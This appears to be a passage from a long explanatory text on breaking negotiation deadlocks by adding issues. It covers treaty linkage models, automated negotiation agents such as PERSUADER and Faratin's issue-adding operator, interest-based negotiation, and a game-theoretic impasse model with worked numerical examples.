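Another remedy is to replace money with a concession of the same kind. According to Scientific American, conflicts over sacred values may be best resolved when both sides consider giving up something they hold dear. Wording also matters. In studies by Tetlock that the article describes, people were more willing to sell an organ for transplant if they heard that this was the only way to prevent deaths. Saving lives gave them an equally important value to weigh against the first. *Reframing Sacred Values*, which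 draws on surveys of three groups involved in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and on interviews with their leaders, also treats reframing an issue as a way past such barriers. Adding a third issue can therefore help when sacred values are at stake, but only if that issue isn't a payment.

### More than two parties

When many parties negotiate, each can leave the agreement and still benefit from what the others do. Countries outside a climate treaty, for example, benefit from its members' emissions cuts because those cuts are a public good. Joint research can be a club good, whose benefits go mainly to members. Economists have therefore proposed linking the two, so that a country that stays out of the climate treaty also loses access to the research.

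Carraro and Marchiori, in *Endogenous strategic issue linkage in international negotiations*, studied how such a link affects both agreements. In their model, identical countries each decide whether to sign. An agreement is stable when no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. They prove that the linked agreement never has more members than the research agreement would have alone.

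A member that leaves the linked agreement gains on emissions, because it stops paying for cuts while the others continue, but loses on research, because it is shut out of some of the benefits. It stays if the loss is at least as large as the gain. When the link has attracted more countries than the climate treaty would have had alone, a member would gain on emissions by leaving. For it to stay, it must also lose on research by leaving, so the linked agreement cannot have grown beyond the size at which countries stop wanting to join the research club.

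Here is an example with ten countries.

| Members | Gain from leaving on emissions | Loss from leaving on research | Does a member of the linked agreement stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 5 | Yes |
| 6 | 3 | 3.5 | Yes |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | No |
| 10 | 7 | 1.5 | No |

On its own, the climate treaty has only three members, because a fourth country would do better outside it. The research agreement attracts all ten countries, since even the tenth would lose by leaving. The linked agreement has six members, so twice as many countries cut their emissions, but four that would have joined the research agreement are now outside it.

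Would the countries choose this link? Carraro and Marchiori let them vote before the talks start, under a rule of unanimity. They also assume that countries are cautious. A country doesn't know whether it will end up as a member or an outsider, so it votes for linkage only if its worst payoff with the link is larger than its best payoff without it. In the usual case, members of the linked agreement do worse than outsiders, so membership is the worst payoff. Without a link, if everyone joins the research, the best position is to share in it while staying out of the climate treaty. Let *P* be a member's payoff and *Q* an outsider's, with *a* for emissions, *t* for research and *n* for the total number of countries. The numbers of members are *c*ₐ for the separate climate treaty and *c*ᵤ for the linked agreement. The countries vote for linkage if

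$$P_a(c_u) - Q_a(c_a) \;>\; P_t(n) - P_t(c_u).$$

The left side is what an outsider to the small climate treaty would gain by joining the larger one, and the right side is what a member of the research club loses when the club shrinks.

Suppose that in the example an outsider to the three-member climate treaty gets 6 and a member of a six-member treaty gets 9. Research membership is worth 9 with ten members and 7 with six. The climate gain of 3 exceeds the research loss of 2, so the countries vote for the link. If membership in the six-member research club were worth only 5.5, the research loss would be 3.5 and the vote would fail, even if the link still doubled the number of countries cutting emissions.

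When outsiders can also benefit from the research, fewer countries join the research agreement, and without a link a country does best by staying out of both agreements. The condition is then the same, except that the first term on the right is an outsider's payoff from the research agreement. The conditions are easier to meet under majority voting or when members can keep more of the research benefits to themselves. The cost of negotiating two issues together makes them harder to meet.

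A link can also fail because of how the remaining parties would respond if one of them left. Conconi and Perroni modelled three identical countries that negotiate over trade and pollution. Under one set of assumptions, in which trade matters little, the payoffs are as follows.

| Arrangement | Country that leaves | Each of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| All three keep both agreements | 0.907 | 0.907 |
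| One leaves; the others keep both agreements | 0.923 | 0.866 |
| One leaves; the others keep only the trade agreement | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| No agreements | 0.863 | 0.863 |

If the link is tied, the two countries that remain after one leaves must keep both agreements or drop both. They prefer to keep both, which gives them 0.866 instead of 0.863. The country that leaves then gets 0.923, more than the 0.907 it had as a member, so the three-way agreement collapses. If the link is optional, the remaining two would stop cutting pollution but keep their trade agreement, for 0.868. Leaving would then be worth only 0.859, so no country leaves. The optional link prevents departures because it gives the remaining countries a credible response, although they never have to use it.

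In another case, where trade matters more and the remaining two countries gain more from cutting pollution together, the tied link is better. Each country gets 0.722 if all three cooperate on everything. Under an optional link, one country can leave the pollution agreement but stay in the trade agreement, which gives it 0.742. The other two get 0.697 if they continue to cut pollution together and 0.696 if they stop, so they continue, and the country that left keeps its gain. A tied link would force it out of the trade agreement too, and it would get only 0.642. With three or more parties, an optional link is not always safe, because it lets each party take the benefits of one issue without contributing to the other.

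Conconi and Perroni then tried 190 combinations of assumptions about how important imports are and how the harm from pollution grows. Tying the issues changed whether the full agreement was stable in 37% of the combinations. In 90% of those, it made an unstable agreement stable. In the other 10%, or about 4% of all combinations, it made a stable agreement unstable. The results also depend on how the countries divide their gains. Under a different bargaining rule, Nash bargaining without side payments, tying the issues made no difference in either of the two examples above.

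The few harmful cases could still be important. Conconi and Perroni conclude that tying is likely to help with environmental problems that are small compared with the gains from trade, but is more likely to hinder agreement on broad problems such as climate change. Where tying would do harm, they suggest letting countries negotiate issues together or separately, and use trade measures against a country that breaks a separate environmental agreement.

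## How can a software agent choose an issue to add?

An optional link protects the original deal, but the agent still has to decide which issue to propose. If the parties can pay each other, the new issue needs a joint surplus at least as large as the gap between their limits, which was 10 in the hosting talks. The agent can calculate its own part of that surplus but has to guess the other side's, because the other side's offers don't yet cover the new issue.

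Jennings, Faratin and colleagues (2001), in *Automated Negotiation*, an overview of methods in the field, call the range of issues under discussion the "negotiation object" and sort systems by what agents may do to it. In the simplest systems, agents can only accept or reject a contract. In others, they can change the values of the issues. The most flexible systems let agents add or remove issues, as a car salesman does by offering a year's free insurance to close a sale. A counter-offer can also add an issue, as when one agent asks for service X and the other offers X in return for service Z.

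### Looking up past disputes

The computer scientist Katia Sycara built PERSUADER, an early program that mediates between a company and its union and changes the terms of the negotiation when they get stuck. *Patching up Old Plans* (Sycara, 1988) describes how the program uses a memory of earlier disputes and contracts.

In one example, the union at Thompson Inc., a maker of airplane frames, wants a 15% wage increase, a 7% pension increase, no subcontracting, and strict seniority in layoffs and promotions. The company wants no increases, unlimited subcontracting and full control over layoffs. PERSUADER finds no contract from a competitor, so it starts from one at a similar company, which raised wages by 10% and pensions by 4% and allowed subcontracting for limited periods. That contract has no clause on layoffs, so the program takes one from another company that considers seniority together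 with ability. It then raises the wage and pension increases to 12% and 5% to allow for differences in industry and region. Finally, it subtracts 1.5 points from each, because Thompson has recently made losses of 3% and the program's rule of thumb is to subtract half the loss.

Before PERSUADER proposes the contract, it searches its memory for earlier failures with the same terms. It finds a case in which a union complained because its employer subcontracted work instead of recalling workers it had laid off. PERSUADER therefore adds a condition that neither party had asked for, which is that subcontracting must not take work away from union members.

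If a party rejects the proposal, the program records an impasse. Sycara uses the word for any rejected compromise, a much weaker condition than deadlock. PERSUADER indexes each impasse by the issue and the reason for the objection, and stores the solution with it. Thompson objects to the seniority clause because many of its key employees are junior and would be laid off first. The program finds an earlier impasse over the same issue for the same reason and copies its solution, which exempts key employees and lets the company name them. This splits one issue into two, as Holbrooke did with the UN dues.

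PERSUADER tries persuasion before it changes any terms, since a change that satisfies one party may upset the other. In *Resolving Goal Conflicts via Negotiation*, Sycara describes its arguments as a way to alter the parties' utilities until they converge on a compromise. When persuasion fails, the program looks for a change that would raise the objecting party's satisfaction by more than it might lower the other's. PERSUADER's test is close to the joint-surplus test, but it compares the satisfaction of two different parties, so it works only if the program scores both on a common scale. A change that passes may still not satisfy the objecting party enough for it to agree, and the program then has to look for another.

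Sycara later presented the method as a general one in *Problem Restructuring in Negotiation* (1991). Restructuring the problem can change how the parties see the issues and so break a deadlock. The program gets ideas for restructuring from the parties' goals, the relations between those goals, and past negotiations. An article by Szpakowicz, Koperczak and colleagues (1991) in the same issue of *Management Science* describes rule-based negotiation models that can change their own structure as the talks develop, using a house purchase as the example.

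It is unclear how well PERSUADER worked. *Sycara (1991) Problem Restructuring in Negotiation* (2009), a blog post about the 1991 article, reports that a search of some of Sycara's other papers found no evaluation. According to the post, filling the memory took nine months and drew on arbitration awards, the labour relations literature and two human experts. As a mediator, PERSUADER also has an advantage over an agent for one side, because both parties tell it what they object to, why, and how much the matter means to them.

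### Adding the issue with the best score

In *Designing Responsive and Deliberative Automated Negotiators* (1999), Faratin, Sierra and colleagues let agents that bargain for one side change the list of issues as well as concede. Their group had published the concession formula a year earlier. The test case was a private network for a video meeting. Users' agents bargained with service providers' agents, which bargained in turn with agents for the companies that ran the network.

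Some issues, such as price, are "core" issues that no agent may remove. Agents can add or drop the others, which are non-core. A service provider's agent might open with bandwidth as the only measure of quality. If it asks for high bandwidth, the network company's agent may respond by adding packet loss, the share of data lost in transit, and proposing a high value for it. If the users then decide that an audio call is enough, the service provider's agent can drop bandwidth.

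Either agent can pause the exchange of offers to propose a new list of issues. The other can accept the list, propose a different one, or withdraw from this side discussion, in which case the negotiation continues with the old list. But once the agents accept an issue, every offer must give it a value, so its possible values need to include "leave things as they are".

To judge an offer *x*, agent *a* uses the weighted sum from the group's 1998 design,

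$$V^a(x)=\sum_{j} w^a_j\,V^a_j(x[j]), \qquad \sum_j w^a_j=1,$$

in which *x*[*j*] is the value that the offer gives to issue *j*, *V*ⱼ is its score and *w*ⱼ its weight. Let *J* be the set of all issues that the agents know about, *J*ᵗ the set on the table at time *t*, and *D*ⱼ the possible values of issue *j*. The add operator is

$$\mathrm{add}(J^t)=\arg\max_{j\in J-J^t}\Big\{\max_{x[j]\in D_j}V^a\big(x^t\cdot x[j]\big)\Big\}.$$

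The dot means that the agent attaches a value for the new issue to its current offer *x*ᵗ. For each issue not yet under negotiation, the agent finds the highest-scoring value, then picks the issue whose best value scores highest.

The remove operator is similar. The agent deletes each non-core issue from its current offer in turn and drops the one whose absence leaves the highest score:

$$\mathrm{remove}(J^t)=\arg\max_{j\in J^t-J^{core}}V^a\big(x^t_{-j}\big),$$

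where the subscript −*j* marks the offer without issue *j*. Faratin and colleagues also define a more cooperative version. It compares the agent's last offer with the opponent's and drops the issue whose removal makes the two most alike. If the agents are close on price and start time but far apart on security, security goes.

A cooperative version of the add operator could not be defined in the same way because the opponent has made no offer on an issue that is not yet in the talks, so there is nothing to compare. The add operator therefore uses only the agent's own preferences.

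Faratin and colleagues left testing their design to later work. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues report that Faratin's thesis also assumed that both parties knew the list of non-core issues, and left an algorithm for changing that list for future work. Their review calls for more research on how agents could agree on the list of issues, which most models take as fixed. The 2008 model by Lopes and co-authors is an exception because a stalled agent adds an issue as one step of a fixed procedure.

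### Why the best score can pick the wrong issue

When an issue joins the list, the weights must still sum to 1, so the agent has to recompute them. Faratin and colleagues do not say how. The natural way is to shrink the old weights in proportion. Let *r* be the importance of the new issue relative to all the old ones together. If the agent asks for its favourite value on the new issue, which scores 1, its total score changes from *V* to

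$$\frac{V+r}{1+r}.$$

This is higher than *V* unless *V* is already 1, and it grows with *r*. The add operator therefore chooses the issue that matters most to the agent adding it, and sets it to the value that suits that agent best.

In the hosting talks, suppose the seller's agent scores price from 0 at 60 to 1 at 140, so its current request of 100 scores 0.5. The agent can add one of three issues: whether the seller may use the buyer's name and traffic figures in its advertising, which the buyer would dislike; whether the parties sign for two years instead of one; or whether the seller helps move the buyer's website to the new servers.

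| New issue | Worth to seller | Worth to buyer | Seller's score after adding it | Joint surplus | Zone of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising rights | +30 | −26 | 0.64 | +4 | None |
| Two-year contract | +25 | −8 | 0.62 | +17 | 75–82 |
| Help with the move | −5 | +24 | 0.53 | +19 | 105–114 |

The operator picks advertising rights, the only one of the three issues that leaves the talks deadlocked. With those rights included, the seller would accept no less than 70 and the buyer would pay no more than 64. The operator ranks the issues in the reverse order of their joint surplus.

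The score of 0.53 for help with the move is also misleading. The seller's favourite value for that issue is "no help", so its agent would add the issue and then offer nothing. The buyer's agent would make a similar mistake. Keeping its name out of the advertising is worth 26 to the buyer and help with the move only 24, so its operator would also add advertising rights, at the value "none". Both agents would therefore raise the same hopeless issue, with the seller's agent demanding the rights and the buyer's agent refusing them.

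Rescaling the weights can also lead the agent to accept a bad deal. Adding help with the move as an issue, with the value set to "no help", leaves the deal unchanged but raises the seller's score from 0.5 to 0.53. If the agent still accepts any offer that scores 0.5, it will agree to a price of 97.5, below its principal's floor of 100. The agent therefore has to recalculate the lowest score it will accept whenever the list of issues changes.

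A better rule is to add the issue with the largest estimated gain to the other party minus the agent's own cost, counting a gain to the agent as a negative cost. For the seller's agent, this gives −26 + 30 = 4 for advertising rights, −8 + 25 = 17 for the two-year contract and 24 − 5 = 19 for help with the move. When money can change hands, this figure is the joint surplus. The agent would offer help with the move, which costs its principal 5, and recover the cost through a price above 105. If the agents can add several issues and the values are additive, they should add all three, because each has a positive joint surplus. Together the three would add 40, which closes the gap of 10 and leaves a surplus of 30.

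When the parties can't pay each other, as with the sales and design departments, the agent has to look for an issue or combination of issues that leaves each side better off.

The rule needs an estimate of what the other side wants, but the estimate can be rough. The seller's agent would rank the advertising above help with the move only if it underestimated the buyer's dislike of the advertising by more than 15. Mixing up the other two issues would do little harm, since either one ends the deadlock.

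The agent can also let the buyer choose, as Alice did with the rugs. If the agent wants a gain of 3, it offers hosting with advertising rights at 73, a two-year contract at 78 a year, or hosting with help at 108. The buyer would lose 9 with the advertising rights, gain 4 with the two-year contract and gain 6 with the help, so it chooses the help. The agent has found the best of the three issues using only its own principal's values. It still has to guess how large a gain the buyer will let it keep.

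### Asking what the other side is after

An agent can also discover issues that no one has listed by asking why the other side wants what it wants. Roger Fisher and William Ury popularized this approach among human negotiators as interest-based negotiation. *Towards Interest-Based Negotiation* (Rahwan, Sonenberg and Dignum, 2003) gave the first formal account of it for software agents. In the paper's example, two children fight over a banana. One wants to eat it, and the other wants the peel so that the teacher will slip on it. Once they exchange reasons, they can easily agree.

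According to Rahwan and colleagues, an agent's goal may serve a higher goal, follow from the agent's role, rest on beliefs about the world, and depend on smaller goals that the agent must achieve first. Another agent can question any of these. It can show that a supporting belief is wrong, that the plan won't work, or that something else would serve the higher goal as well. It can't show that the goal itself is false, as it could with a belief, because a buyer who simply likes green cars has made no mistake.

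For example, the hosting buyer's goal is a contract it can leave after twelve months. The seller's agent asks why and learns that the buyer fears its traffic will outgrow the server. The seller's agent could dispute the forecast or offer a right to move to a larger server in mid-contract, an issue neither agent had listed. If this right costs the seller 2 a year and removes 6 of the 8 that the longer term costs the buyer, the seller's minimum for the two-year contract rises from 75 to 77 and the buyer's maximum from 82 to 88. The zone of agreement widens from 7 to 11.

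Pasquier, Hollands and colleagues (2010) tested the idea in simulations in *An empirical study of interest-based negotiation*. They wrote that many researchers had published on the approach but almost none had measured whether it helped. Their agents bargain by the monotonic concession protocol but can also stop to ask for the goal behind a request and suggest another way to reach it.

In an example from Pasquier and colleagues, a customer wants to rent a car for four days. The seller opens at $400 and will not go below $300, which the customer can't afford. The seller asks what the car is for and learns that the customer is going to a conference in Sydney. It points out that flying would be cheaper, the customer asks for a ticket at $250, and the seller agrees. If the seller earns $100 on either the car at $400 or the flight at $250, it makes its full profit without conceding. Pasquier and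 colleagues compared agents that could only concede with agents that could also ask about goals, in three types of encounter, and reported advantages for the agents that could ask.

In this example, the flight replaces the car, so the parties have changed the subject of the talks without linking two issues. The solution also depends on the customer's mistaken belief that flights cost more. If both parties had known all the prices, the customer would not have asked for a car. Disclosing goals helps most when the parties know different things about how to achieve them.

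However, Pasquier and colleagues note that a negotiator can weaken its position by revealing its preferences. For example, a customer who mentions that the conference starts tomorrow reveals that they have no time to shop around. The agent can reduce this risk by explaining why it wants the deal without revealing its limit or deadline.

### What the agent has to know and be allowed to do

Both parties need a shared vocabulary of issues, which Faratin and colleagues assumed the agents had. Without one, two agents may agree on "99.9% uptime" when one measures it over a year and the other over a month. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues describe how the parties could build a common list before the talks. Each side brings the issues it cares about, and they drop those that one side cannot supply. They then settle the possible values for each issue, removing Rome from the list of destinations, for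 example, if the travel agency has no flights there. Agents that run on language models can describe an unlisted issue in ordinary words, which partly removes the need for a common list.

The agent also has to learn how much the other side values the new issue. Opponent models that study past offers can't estimate this until the issue enters the talks, so the agent may have to start from records of similar customers, as PERSUADER did with similar companies. It can then learn from the other side's replies. Jennings and colleagues distinguish a counter-offer from a critique, which is a comment on the parts of a proposal that the recipient likes or dislikes. If a buyer's agent answers "the price is fine, but not the advertising", the seller's agent learns more than it would from a plain refusal.

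The receiving agent also has difficulty valuing the new issue. Jennings and colleagues point out that an agent generally has no basis for valuing a new element unless the proposer can argue for its worth. The seller's agent might say that the seller's staff will do in a day what would take the buyer's staff a week. The seller's agent gains if the buyer believes this, so the buyer's agent has to judge how credible the claim is before raising its maximum price.

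Often only the principal knows what a new issue is worth. A buyer's agent with instructions on price alone can't tell whether its principal would mind a two-year contract. Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *Computers That Negotiate on Our Behalf*, propose that agents ask their users such questions during the talks, but only when the answer would be valuable enough to justify the interruption. Suppose the seller offers a two-year contract at 78 a year, and the buyer's loss of flexibility is equally likely to be 8 or 30 a year. The principal then gains 4 or loses 18 a year from the contract. An agent that cannot ask should refuse, because the average is a loss of 7. If it asks, it can accept when the loss of flexibility is 8 and refuse otherwise, for an average gain of 2. It should ask if that gain outweighs the inconvenience to its principal.

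The principal's answers may be unreliable. Baarslag and colleagues note that people find it hard to state their preferences, and that the same outcome can look better or worse depending on whether they see it as a gain or a loss. A principal who dislikes "a commitment for two years" might be happy with "a price guaranteed for two years". The agent should therefore word its questions neutrally rather than simply repeat the seller's description.

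Finally, the agent needs the authority to trade the issue. For example, a principal's approval to pay up to 90 for one year of hosting does not cover paying 156 for two. Jennings and colleagues wrote in 2001 that researchers had barely studied how users should instruct their agents, including how much freedom to give them. In 2017, Baarslag and colleagues still regarded the related problem of learning a user's preferences as mostly unsolved. An agent that lacks authority can settle the new issue provisionally and ask for its principal's approval before it signs.

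### The cost of searching

Every added issue multiplies the number of possible packages. If each issue has five options, *n* issues give 5ⁿ packages. But if each party's value for a package is the sum of its values for the separate issues, and the parties can pay each other, the agent can find the best package by comparing the five options for each issue separately, which takes only 5*n* steps.

| Issues | Possible packages | Steps if the values add up |
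|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 25 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 50 |
| 20 | about 95 trillion | 100 |

If each issue has five options, a program that checks a million packages a second needs about ten seconds for ten issues and about three years for twenty. The agent must also choose which issues to negotiate, and twenty candidates can form more than a million lists. Faratin and colleagues recognised that searching all sequences of additions and removals could take too long. They planned to use anytime algorithms, which keep the best answer found so far and can stop when the negotiation's time limit requires it.

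The shortcut fails when the value of one issue depends on another. Suppose that in the hosting talks, an off-site copy of the buyer's files would cost the seller 5 and be worth 3 to the buyer, and a promise to restore the site within an hour would cost the seller 4 and be worth 2 to the buyer. Each has a joint surplus of −2, so an agent that tests one issue at a time will reject both. But if the buyer gets both, it can cancel an insurance policy that costs 19. The pair is then worth 3 + 2 + 19 = 24 to the buyer and costs the seller 9, for a joint surplus of 15. That closes the gap of 10 and opens a zone of agreement from 109 to 114. An agent with twenty candidate issues would have to check 190 pairs to be sure of finding this one, and 1,140 combinations of three if the benefit required a third issue.

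Lopez-Carmona, Marsa-Maestre and colleagues (2010), in *Addressing stability issues in mediated complex contract negotiations*, study contracts of this kind. They describe an agent's preferences as a set of conditions, each with a value, and a package's utility is the sum of the values of the conditions it meets. The buyer above has three conditions: the copy (3), the quick recovery (2) and both together (19). With many such conditions, utility has many separate peaks instead of rising steadily towards one best package, so methods that improve an offer by small steps can stop at a poor peak. Some researchers use simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse package to escape a minor peak. According to Baarslag and colleagues, even valuing a single package can be very hard in complicated cases.

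Lopez-Carmona and colleagues had earlier designed an auction for these contracts, in which agents send bids to a mediator that looks for packages to fit them. When they analysed how self-interested agents would bid, they found that each agent can favour the packages it values most over those the others are likely to accept. If every agent chooses the strategy that is best for itself, the talks can fail even though good packages exist. They measure this loss with the price of anarchy, the total utility of the best possible outcome divided by that of the worst outcome in which no agent would gain by changing its strategy alone. The ratio was infinite in some of their cases. They propose that the mediator process the bids further after receiving them, so that an agent's bidding strategy has less influence on which deals the mediator finds.

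## What does a formal model of a stalled agent negotiation show?

An agent can use the rules of the last section to find a promising issue, but not to predict whether an opponent that keeps refusing will accept the new package. Lopes and colleagues try to answer this question with game theory in the 2008 paper that defines impasse as a state with no quick or easy resolution. Most earlier models assumed that negotiations succeed. According to Lopes et al. (2008), a review from the same year, Lopes's group had let agents add and remove issues in a 2002 model but postponed the formal treatment because restructuring a problem is such a creative task.

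### Four issues and an immediate agreement

In the paper's example, one agent acts for the sales department of a company that makes men's suits and the other for its logistics department. They bargain over four issues, each of which they can divide like a pie of size 1. Sales gets a share *x*ₗ of issue *l* and logistics gets the rest. A deal in period *t* gives them the utilities

$$U_S=\delta_S^{\,t-1}\,(a x_1+b x_2+x_3+x_4),$$

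$$U_L=\delta_L^{\,t-1}\,\big[(1-x_1)+(1-x_2)+c(1-x_3)+d(1-x_4)\big].$$

The weights satisfy *a* > *b* > 1 and *d* > *c* > 1, so sales puts more weight on issues 1 and 2 and logistics puts more weight on issues 3 and 4. The discount factors δ are slightly below 1, so each period of delay slightly reduces both agents' payoffs. The agents take turns making offers that cover all four issues. There is no deadline, each agent knows the other's preferences, and both get 0 if they never agree.

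If logistics refuses an offer, it can make its own one period later. Sales therefore has to give logistics only as much as that later deal is worth to logistics now. To give up as little of its own value as possible, sales can follow a rule from Lopes, Novais and Coelho, in *Interdisciplinary Approach to Automated Negotiation*, and first give away the issue on which its own weight is smallest relative to the other side's. For sales that is issue 4, followed by issue 3. Logistics does the same, giving away issue 1 and then most of issue 2.

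In equilibrium, where neither agent can gain by changing only its own strategy, sales offers (1, 1, *x*₃, 0) and logistics would offer (1, *x*₂, 0, 0). The two unknown shares satisfy

$$c(1-x_3)+d=\delta_L\,[(1-x_2)+c+d], \qquad a+b x_2=\delta_S\,(a+b+x_3).$$

The equation on the left makes logistics indifferent between accepting and waiting, and the one on the right does the same for sales. Together they give

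$$x_3=\frac{\delta_S\delta_L(a+b)-\delta_L(a+b+bc+bd)+bc+bd}{bc-\delta_S\delta_L}.$$

Lopes and colleagues report the agents' benefits in their example but not the weights. Those benefits can be reproduced with *a* = 1.9, *b* = 1.8, *c* = 1.8 and *d* = 1.9. If both discount factors are 0.99, sales asks for all of issues 1 and 2 and 1.3% of issue 3, which leaves logistics with a benefit of 3.68. Logistics could refuse and get 3.71 one period later, but that is also worth 3.68 now, so it accepts at once.

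As the discount factors approach 1, *x*₃ shrinks to 0 and the division approaches (1, 1, 0, 0). Each agent then gets everything on the two issues it cares about most, for a utility of 3.7. The deal is Pareto-efficient because sales could get more only by taking part of issue 3, which is worth 1 to sales and 1.8 to logistics.

### A competitive opponent and a fifth issue

If both agents play these strategies, they never reach a deadlock. Lopes and colleagues therefore assume that the logistics agent is competitive, so it starts with high demands and concedes little. *Concession Behaviour in Automated Negotiation*, a later paper by Lopes and Coelho, quantifies such behaviour. An agent with a "tough" tactic concedes at most 5% of the remaining distance to its limit at each turn, so after ten turns at least about 60% of the original distance remains. An agent with a "stalemate" tactic concedes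 nothing.

Sales makes its equilibrium offer and logistics refuses it. Logistics then demands more, and sales refuses because it would gain more if logistics accepted its offer in the next period. This can continue indefinitely. Sales's reason for refusing is poor, because logistics has just turned that offer down.

Before the talks, each agent sorts its issues into major ones, such as price, and minor ones, such as maintenance policies, and the agents put only the major ones on the agenda. To escape a stall, an agent searches its minor issues for one on which it believes a concession would help the opponent more than it would hurt the agent itself. It adds this issue to the agenda and uses the difference in value to make an offer that is better for the opponent than any earlier one and as good as possible for itself. The choice of issue thus depends on what the opponent wants, unlike in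 the add operator of Faratin and co-authors.

Let the new issue be worth 1 to sales and *e* to logistics, with *d* > *c* > *e* > 1, and let τ be the number of periods the agents have lost. The new utilities are

$$U_S=\delta_S^{\,t-1+\tau}(a x_1+b x_2+x_3+x_4)+\delta_S^{\,t-1}x_5,$$

$$U_L=\delta_L^{\,t-1+\tau}\big[(1-x_1)+(1-x_2)+c(1-x_3)+d(1-x_4)\big]+\delta_L^{\,t-1}e(1-x_5).$$

The original issues have lost value during the stall, while the new one has not. According to Lopes and colleagues, sales now offers (1, 1, 0, 0, *x*₅) in equilibrium, logistics would offer (1, *x*₂, 0, 0, 0), and they agree at once. As the discount factors approach 1, the division approaches (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), so logistics gets all of the new issue.

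### Two orders of suits

David, the director of sales, has orders for 10,000 and 5,000 suits. Martin, the director of logistics, says the job will take four months, but David's customer wants the suits in two months. The four major issues are the quantity and delivery date of each order. David cares more about the large order and Martin cares more about the small one, so in the four-issue deal David gets the terms he wants on the large order and Martin gets the terms he wants on the small one.

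Sales also has a minor issue, the right to attend sales meetings that interest the logistics department. If *e* is 1.6, the agents' shares and values are as follows.

| Issue | Worth to sales | Worth to logistics | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity, large order | 1.9 | 1 | Sales |
| Date, large order | 1.8 | 1 | Sales |
| Quantity, small order | 1 | 1.8 | Logistics |
| Date, small order | 1 | 1.9 | Logistics |
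| Meeting attendance (added) | 1 | 1.6 | Logistics |

Lopes and colleagues report each agent's benefit as a share of what it would get if it won every issue. In the four-issue deal, each agent gets 3.7 out of a possible 5.7, or about 0.65. With the meetings added, logistics gets 5.3 out of 7.3, or about 0.725, while sales' share falls to about 0.55.

Sales still gets a utility of 3.7 from the original issues. Its score falls to 0.55 (3.7/6.7) because the new issue would be worth 1 to it, which raises its maximum to 6.7, and sales has given that issue away entirely. If sales could already decide who attended the meetings, giving up that control is a real loss worth 1. The model leaves this out because it assumes that neither agent gets anything from the new issue without a deal.

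Sales still loses less by using the new issue to satisfy logistics. To give logistics 5.3 using only the four original issues, sales would have to give up all of issue 2 and 60% of issue 1, which would leave it with 0.76 instead of 3.7.

### Weights for which the solution fails

The paper's conditions do not guarantee the five-issue result. Suppose *a* = 1.3, *b* = 1.2, *c* = 1.3, *d* = 1.4 and *e* = 1.1. These weights are close together and in the required order, but with discount factors of 0.99, the formula for logistics's counter-offer assigns sales about 103% of issue 2, which is impossible.

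When the discount factors are equal and close to 1, the solution works only if

$$e(a+b)\;\ge\;c+d+e.$$

This condition compares how much the new issue changes each agent's utility, as a proportion of the utility it already has. For each unit of the new issue that sales keeps, sales gains 1/(*a* + *b*) of its total utility and logistics loses *e*/(*c* + *d* + *e*) of its own. Sales gives away the whole issue only if its proportional gain is no larger than logistics's proportional loss. In the suits example, the gain is 0.27 and the loss is 0.30, so the solution holds. With the smaller weights, the gain is 0.40 and the loss is 0.29, so it does not.

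The agents would instead share the new issue. When both are very patient, the equilibrium of such a game approaches the deal with the largest product of utilities, as Zeuthen's rule did in the monotonic concession protocol. Here, sales would keep 48% of the new issue and end with about 2.98, instead of the 2.5 in the paper's solution. Logistics would end with about 3.27 instead of 3.8. Both would still do better than in the four-issue deal, which gave them 2.5 and 2.7, so the new issue still helps, though the failure affects who gains.

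No permitted value of *e* would fix the solution for these weights, because *e* would have to be at least 1.8 and the model requires it to be below *c*, which is 1.3. If the four original weights are all about equal to *w*, a suitable *e* exists only when *w* is above 1.5. Lopes and colleagues' result therefore holds only if the agents' priorities differ strongly, as they do in the suits example.

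Both solutions also depend on how patient the agents are relative to each other. In the suits example, suppose sales loses 2% of the value each period and logistics loses 1%, which is plausible because David's customer is waiting. The formula for the four-issue game then gives sales a slightly negative share of issue 3, so the agents would instead settle on a deal in which logistics also gets about 14% of issue 2. The limit (1, 1, 0, 0) requires the two agents' losses from delay to be similar as well as small.

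### An acceptable deal from the start

In the hosting talks, the agents could not agree because no price suited both parties. In the suits example, each agent would gain 3.7 from a deal and nothing from endless disagreement, so a zone of agreement always existed. The new issue makes a deal that was already possible more generous to one side.

Private information is not the obstacle either, because each agent knows the other's preferences. This assumption makes the stall hard to explain. If sales kept to its equilibrium strategy, logistics would lose by refusing, because an offer worth 3.68 now would be worth 3.60 two periods later. Logistics refuses because Lopes and colleagues assume it is competitive.

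The paper then assumes that the logistics agent may stop being competitive. In equilibrium, the five-issue game ends in immediate agreement, but this requires both agents to play their equilibrium strategies, and logistics has just failed to do so in the four-issue game. In the suits example, the paper suggests that Martin may reconsider, adopt a different style and accept. The mathematics shows that the new offer is better for logistics, but not that a competitive agent would accept it.

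Whether logistics accepts the five-issue offer depends on the minimum it requires. If it requires a value of at least 5, it rejects the four-issue offer of 3.7 and accepts the five-issue offer of 5.3. If it requires 80% of the most it could get, the new issue raises its minimum from 4.56 to 5.84, so it rejects both offers. If it requires a greater benefit than sales gets, it accepts the five-issue offer, which gives logistics 0.725 and sales 0.55.

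Lopes, Novais and Coelho recognise part of this problem in a companion paper, *Towards an Interdisciplinary Framework for Automated Negotiation*, where they write that assuming complete information is of limited use to designers and that an opponent may not behave as a sophisticated utility maximiser. Their *Automated Bilateral Negotiation and Bargaining Impasse* (2008), another companion paper, presents the same procedure alongside strategies that social scientists have observed in people.

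### What stops an opponent from stalling?

Since the agents know everything about the game, a logistics agent that isn't competitive could also work out that refusing the first offer brings a better one. Suppose sales adds the meetings at its next turn, two periods later. The table compares what logistics gets by accepting the first offer with what it gets by refusing it, making an unreasonable demand and then accepting the five-issue offer. All values are discounted to the first period, so the delay also reduces the value of the meetings.

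| Discount factor of both agents | Logistics accepts the first offer | Logistics stalls, then accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3.68 | 5.15 |
| 0.9 | 3.45 | 3.94 |
| 0.8 | 3.19 | 2.91 |

An agent gains by stalling unless delay greatly reduces the value of a deal. At a discount factor of 0.99, logistics would get 3.89 even after stalling for thirty periods, more than it could get by agreeing at once. The model assumes discount factors close to 1, where the gain from stalling is largest.

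The procedure therefore undermines the four-issue equilibrium. The first offer from sales was acceptable only because logistics could expect nothing better, but logistics can expect better once it knows how sales responds to a refusal. If both agents foresee this, sales should offer the meetings in the first period, which avoids the impasse and makes the procedure unnecessary.

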